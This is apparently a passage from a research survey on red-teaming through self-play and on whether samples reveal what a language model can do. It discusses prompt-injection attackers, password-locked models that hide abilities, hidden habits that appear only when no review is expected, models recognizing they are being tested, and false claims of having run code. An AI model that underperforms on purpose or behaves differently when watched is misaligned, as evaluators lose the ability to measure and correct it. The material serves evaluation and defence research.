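Several later methods vary the roles in self-play. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a single model as both attacker and defender, and also replays earlier experience. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third role that evaluates the exchange. Training the evaluator might help it recognize new attacks, but it also makes it harder to assume that the evaluator's judgments are correct.

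In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft train separate attacker and defender models in alternation with GRPO. The attacker first trains alone, because otherwise the defender wins too easily and neither model learns much. The table compares their defenders, all based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with published results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, a 2025 method that also uses two models. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of harmful answers, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless requests in XSTest.

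| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender on all three tests. AdvGame was even safer on two of them but refused many more harmless requests. The row for Self-RedTeam may understate its performance, since for the same base model Liu and colleagues report 22.2 percent on DAN and 96.0 percent of harmless XSTest requests answered.

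The GRPO attacker settled on a narrow set of framings, and two methods for keeping its token probabilities spread out did not solve this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this narrowness is why the defender remained weak on DAN. They propose rewarding new strategies directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of these systems. OpenAI trained the attacker from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker mainly practices prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. It can try an attack on the defender and revise it based on the result before submitting it.

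In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few strategies. Adding many defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. Many attacks aimed at one of nine defenders failed against the others. In another run, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the two sides were improving and not just cycling through strategies. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence of an equilibrium.

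OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a set of scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, new attacks by GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, but they had written them against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. It resisted 95.9 percent of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. On kinds of tasks and strong attacks kept out of training, its defense succeeded between just over 50 and 89 percent of the time. GPT-Red could change only one tool result or a few unimportant files in each attack, and it had less practice with images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. GPT-5.6's low failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how well it resists broader attacks or attacks of those less practiced kinds.

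## Whether samples show what a model can do

Red teaming looks for outputs that a model can produce but shouldn't. But when none of a model's samples show a behavior, evaluators often want to conclude that the model can't produce it. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what "can" means.

### Tendency, performance and latent ability

Suppose a model writes Korean in 1 of every 10,000 texts it produces from nearly empty prompts. When asked to translate Korean sentences, it gets 40 percent right with greedy decoding. After fine-tuning on eight good translations, it gets 85 percent right on new sentences. The 1 in 10,000 rate describes the model's tendency, which is what it writes with almost no prompting. The 40 percent is its performance under a particular prompt and sampler. The 85 percent is an estimate of its latent ability, which is what it could achieve after modest further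 training.

None of these numbers determines the others. A model may rarely write about a subject it knows well, and the programming gains from simple self-distillation show that a benchmark score can understate how well a model would perform after a little training.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In their terms, a model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. Latent ability includes them, but its definition has to limit the amount of training,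 because enough training can teach a model almost anything.

### The argument from absence

Someone who concludes from samples that a model lacks an ability makes three assumptions. The first is that if many samples contain no success, the success rate under that prompt and sampler must be close to zero. The second is that if the rate is close to zero there, no other reasonable prompt would raise it much. The third is that if no prompt raises it, a little training wouldn't either.

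Estimating a success rate from samples is mostly a matter of statistics. If all of a hundred samples fail, the 3/n rule excludes only success rates above about 3 percent. The model could still have an ability that works 1 percent of the time, and a user who can take a thousand samples and recognize a good one could use it. The grader can also miss successes. When Llama answered mathematics problems with code after simple self-distillation, its samples were a fair measure of its test performance but a poor measure of how much mathematics it knew.

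The other two steps, from one prompt to all prompts and from prompting to training, are harder to check, because failing to find a better prompt doesn't show that none exists.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well training uncovers hidden abilities by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They fine-tuned each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In programming, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters answered about as badly as Pythia-1B, a small older model, unless it saw the password. Worked examples in the prompt and simple jailbreaks did not bring out the strong answers, and neither did guesses at the password unless they were very close.

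An evaluator without the password would have seen weak answers in sample after sample. Yet fine-tuning on a few good answers, without the password, usually recovered most of the hidden ability. In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually recovered the ability in the others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password.

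The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the unlocked model outperformed Llama-7B but stayed below its own hidden level of performance, however many it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this limitation weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

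They also tried to recover the abilities from the models' own samples, using a reward for correct answers. In one method, the model went through 50 rounds, each time answering 640 problems and training on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faults in code, as long as some of the weak answers were good. It recovered much less in mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. It recovered nothing when the model had learned to write random tokens.

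The mathematics result is the most useful one here because a few demonstrations recovered nearly the whole ability in the same setting. Even the 32,000 samples from all 50 rounds would usually miss a one-in-a-million solution. So a handful of outside examples can recover an ability that is absent from a large set of self-samples and that training that selects among those samples could not recover.

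Evaluators of the strongest models face this problem in practice because good demonstrations may not exist, as was the case for the local smoothing conjecture.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. The researchers had trained them directly on the strong answers, which probably made those answers easier to recover. In a toy task with very small models, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

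### Uncovering an ability or teaching it

If a model does well after fine-tuning, a skeptic can object that the fine-tuning taught it the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, accept that performance before training can't settle this, because a latent ability and an absent one can look identical. They propose to measure how much the model had to learn:

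EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum measures how surprising the examples were when the model first saw them, and subtracting n · L removes the surprise that remains after training. The difference is the excess description length, the amount of useful information the model learned from the data.

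Suppose two models guess at random on questions with four options, so their loss is 2 bits per answer. The first model needs only one example to identify the task, after which its loss drops to 0.1 bits and stays there. Over 100 examples, its excess description length is 2 + 99 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.1, or 1.9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.1 over 1,000 examples, which gives an excess description length of about 950 bits. Both models started at chance and ended with the same loss, but the second needed about 500 times as much information to get there.

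*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and reports that bringing out existing knowledge takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new ability to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from a single example are enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

Experiments that limit the number of trained parameters point to a similar conclusion. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands can close 95 percent. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, after reinforcement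 learning trained just 13 parameters. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to store a method for solving such problems, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the frozen weights already.

But the training may not have uncovered much mathematics either. Part of the gain in experiments like this can come from learning the expected format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from learning the task. The result also depended on the training method. Fine-tuning on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. A small update is therefore good evidence that an ability was latent, but a large one may only show that the training method was a poor fit. This complicates the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

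The same idea can help find hidden tendencies. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the answer. They could not tell the two models apart using ten prompting attacks. They then fine-tuned both on open examples of the habit while updating only a small, random share of the parameters. The model that already had the habit picked it up faster. Neither model learned the habit if they updated too few parameters, and both did if they updated all of them.

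Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5 percent of the adapter's parameters were trained, the false claims reached 64 percent of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviors stayed at zero. This could be because the model already had the first tendency and lacked the others, or because safety training had made the other two harder to learn. A test on Gemma 3 avoids this problem because its control behaviors were answering in Greek and mentioning birds, and there is no reason for safety training to suppress those. Gemma learned to express distress, a tendency it is known to have, with fewer trained parameters than it needed for either control behavior. The researchers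 have not yet compared the method with other audits under realistic conditions.

### Refusals, denials and behavior under test

A model's refusal to do something, or its statement that it can't, is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. In Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, Claude 3 Sonnet was asked about drawing pictures out of text characters, which it can do. It answered that it could draw a cat, a mango or a person skiing this way, but not a bomb, death or tear gas. In about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, it answered that it could draw only the pleasant one, and the reverse never happened.

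The wording of the question probably contributed, because asking whether a program that only writes text is "physically" able to draw is confusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not behave this way, and Anthropic makes no claim about how common such denials are. Still, an evaluator who had asked only about bombs would have concluded that the model lacked an ability, when the next prompt could have shown otherwise.

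Evaluators can separate refusal from inability by testing a version of the model without safeguards. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common ways to bring out an ability: prompting a model trained only to be helpful, and fine-tuning on the task. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of the same model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. One early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Samples from the updated version would suggest that the model could not help with the subject, when the main change was in how often it refused.

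A model could also underperform on purpose. Even without that intent, it may behave differently in a test than in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays a finding from the report OpenAI published with those models in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects later versions to know this all the time unless OpenAI changes course. A model can recognize a test without acting differently in it, and more signs of recognition don't measure how far off the scores are. But they weaken the assumption that test samples come from the same distribution as samples in use, and drawing more samples in the same test can't fix that.

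### What happens to an ability that the samples omit

Training on samples can both reveal and change what a model can do. Suppose a model can multiply, but a filter or truncation removed all multiplication from the text it trains on. Training then makes the model less likely to write multiplication, but the ability may remain in the weights.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output is the product ab, where a stands for the ability and b for a switch that lets the ability reach the output. The weights start at a = 5 and b = 1, and gradient descent then trains the output from 5 toward zero. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, each weight changes in proportion to the other, which keeps a² − b² at its starting value of 24. Training therefore ends with the switch off, at b = 0, and the ability almost intact, at a = √24, or about 4.9.

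A fresh network in which both weights are 0.1 has an output of 0.01, nearly the same as the old network's. If we train both toward an output of 5, the output at first rises at a rate proportional to a² + b². That sum is 24 for the old network and 0.02 for the fresh one, so the old network starts to relearn about 1,200 times faster.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in language models. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then used the English-only model as the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's probabilities on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero, so both predicted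 Korean as badly as the teacher, which had not been trained on Korean.

The researchers then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and judged each model by the rate at which it recovered the most. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the teacher. A second experiment, with 300-million-parameter models that lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

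A developer who wants to remove an ability usually can't find a teacher model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the ability in the original model and used the result as the teacher. The best of the three methods they tried on arithmetic was to train the model to give nearly uniform predictions on the unwanted material. This cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8 to 1.3 percent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5 to about 80 percent. The suppressed model relearned the lost skill quickly, but a fresh student trained to copy its outputs did so much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

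Other work confirms that suppression alone does not remove knowledge from a model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few relevant examples fully restored knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise's strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. A larger α slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. When tested on Gemma-2-2B with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, it again slowed relearning, but the model's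 general-knowledge score was 4.88 percent lower on average. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

These students copied the teacher's probabilities on existing text, not on text the teacher had sampled. A fresh student trained only on samples would get even less exposure to an omitted ability, so it should lack that ability at least as thoroughly, but this experiment didn't test that. Such a student would also miss rare things that the developer wanted to keep. The fresh start is also essential because a student that shares its teacher's base parameters can inherit traits even from unrelated text, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

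A model's samples are therefore a better guide to what a fresh student trained on them can do than to what the model that wrote them can do. Some models solve fewer problems after reinforcement learning, even with 256 attempts at each, and whether they have lost the solutions could be tested with a few worked examples. If these quickly restored a model's ability to solve the problems, the training had suppressed the solutions rather than erased them.

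### When samples are a fair guide

How far samples can be trusted depends on which claim they are meant to support.

| Claim | What the samples need |
|---|---|
| The model rarely does this in use | prompts, chat template and sampler that match real use; enough samples to bound the rate; no sign that the model treats the test differently |
| The model can't do this when asked | several reasonable prompts; many attempts; a grader that accepts any correct format; a version that doesn't refuse |
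| A little training wouldn't bring it out | samples taken after fine-tuning on good demonstrations and after training with a reward |

Successes are much easier to interpret than failures. One correct program that passes thorough tests shows that the model can write it with the prompt and sampler that produced it. The main exceptions are tasks where a guess can succeed or the prompt gave away the answer. A failure is evidence that the model lacks an ability only to the extent that the test would have elicited the ability if the model had it.

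Password locking offers a way to check this. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator can copy the model, lock a comparable ability it is known to have, and try to recover that ability with the same prompts and training. If the attempt fails, the failure of those methods on the original is little evidence that the original lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the negative result is stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because an ability that nobody deliberately locked may be harder to recover.
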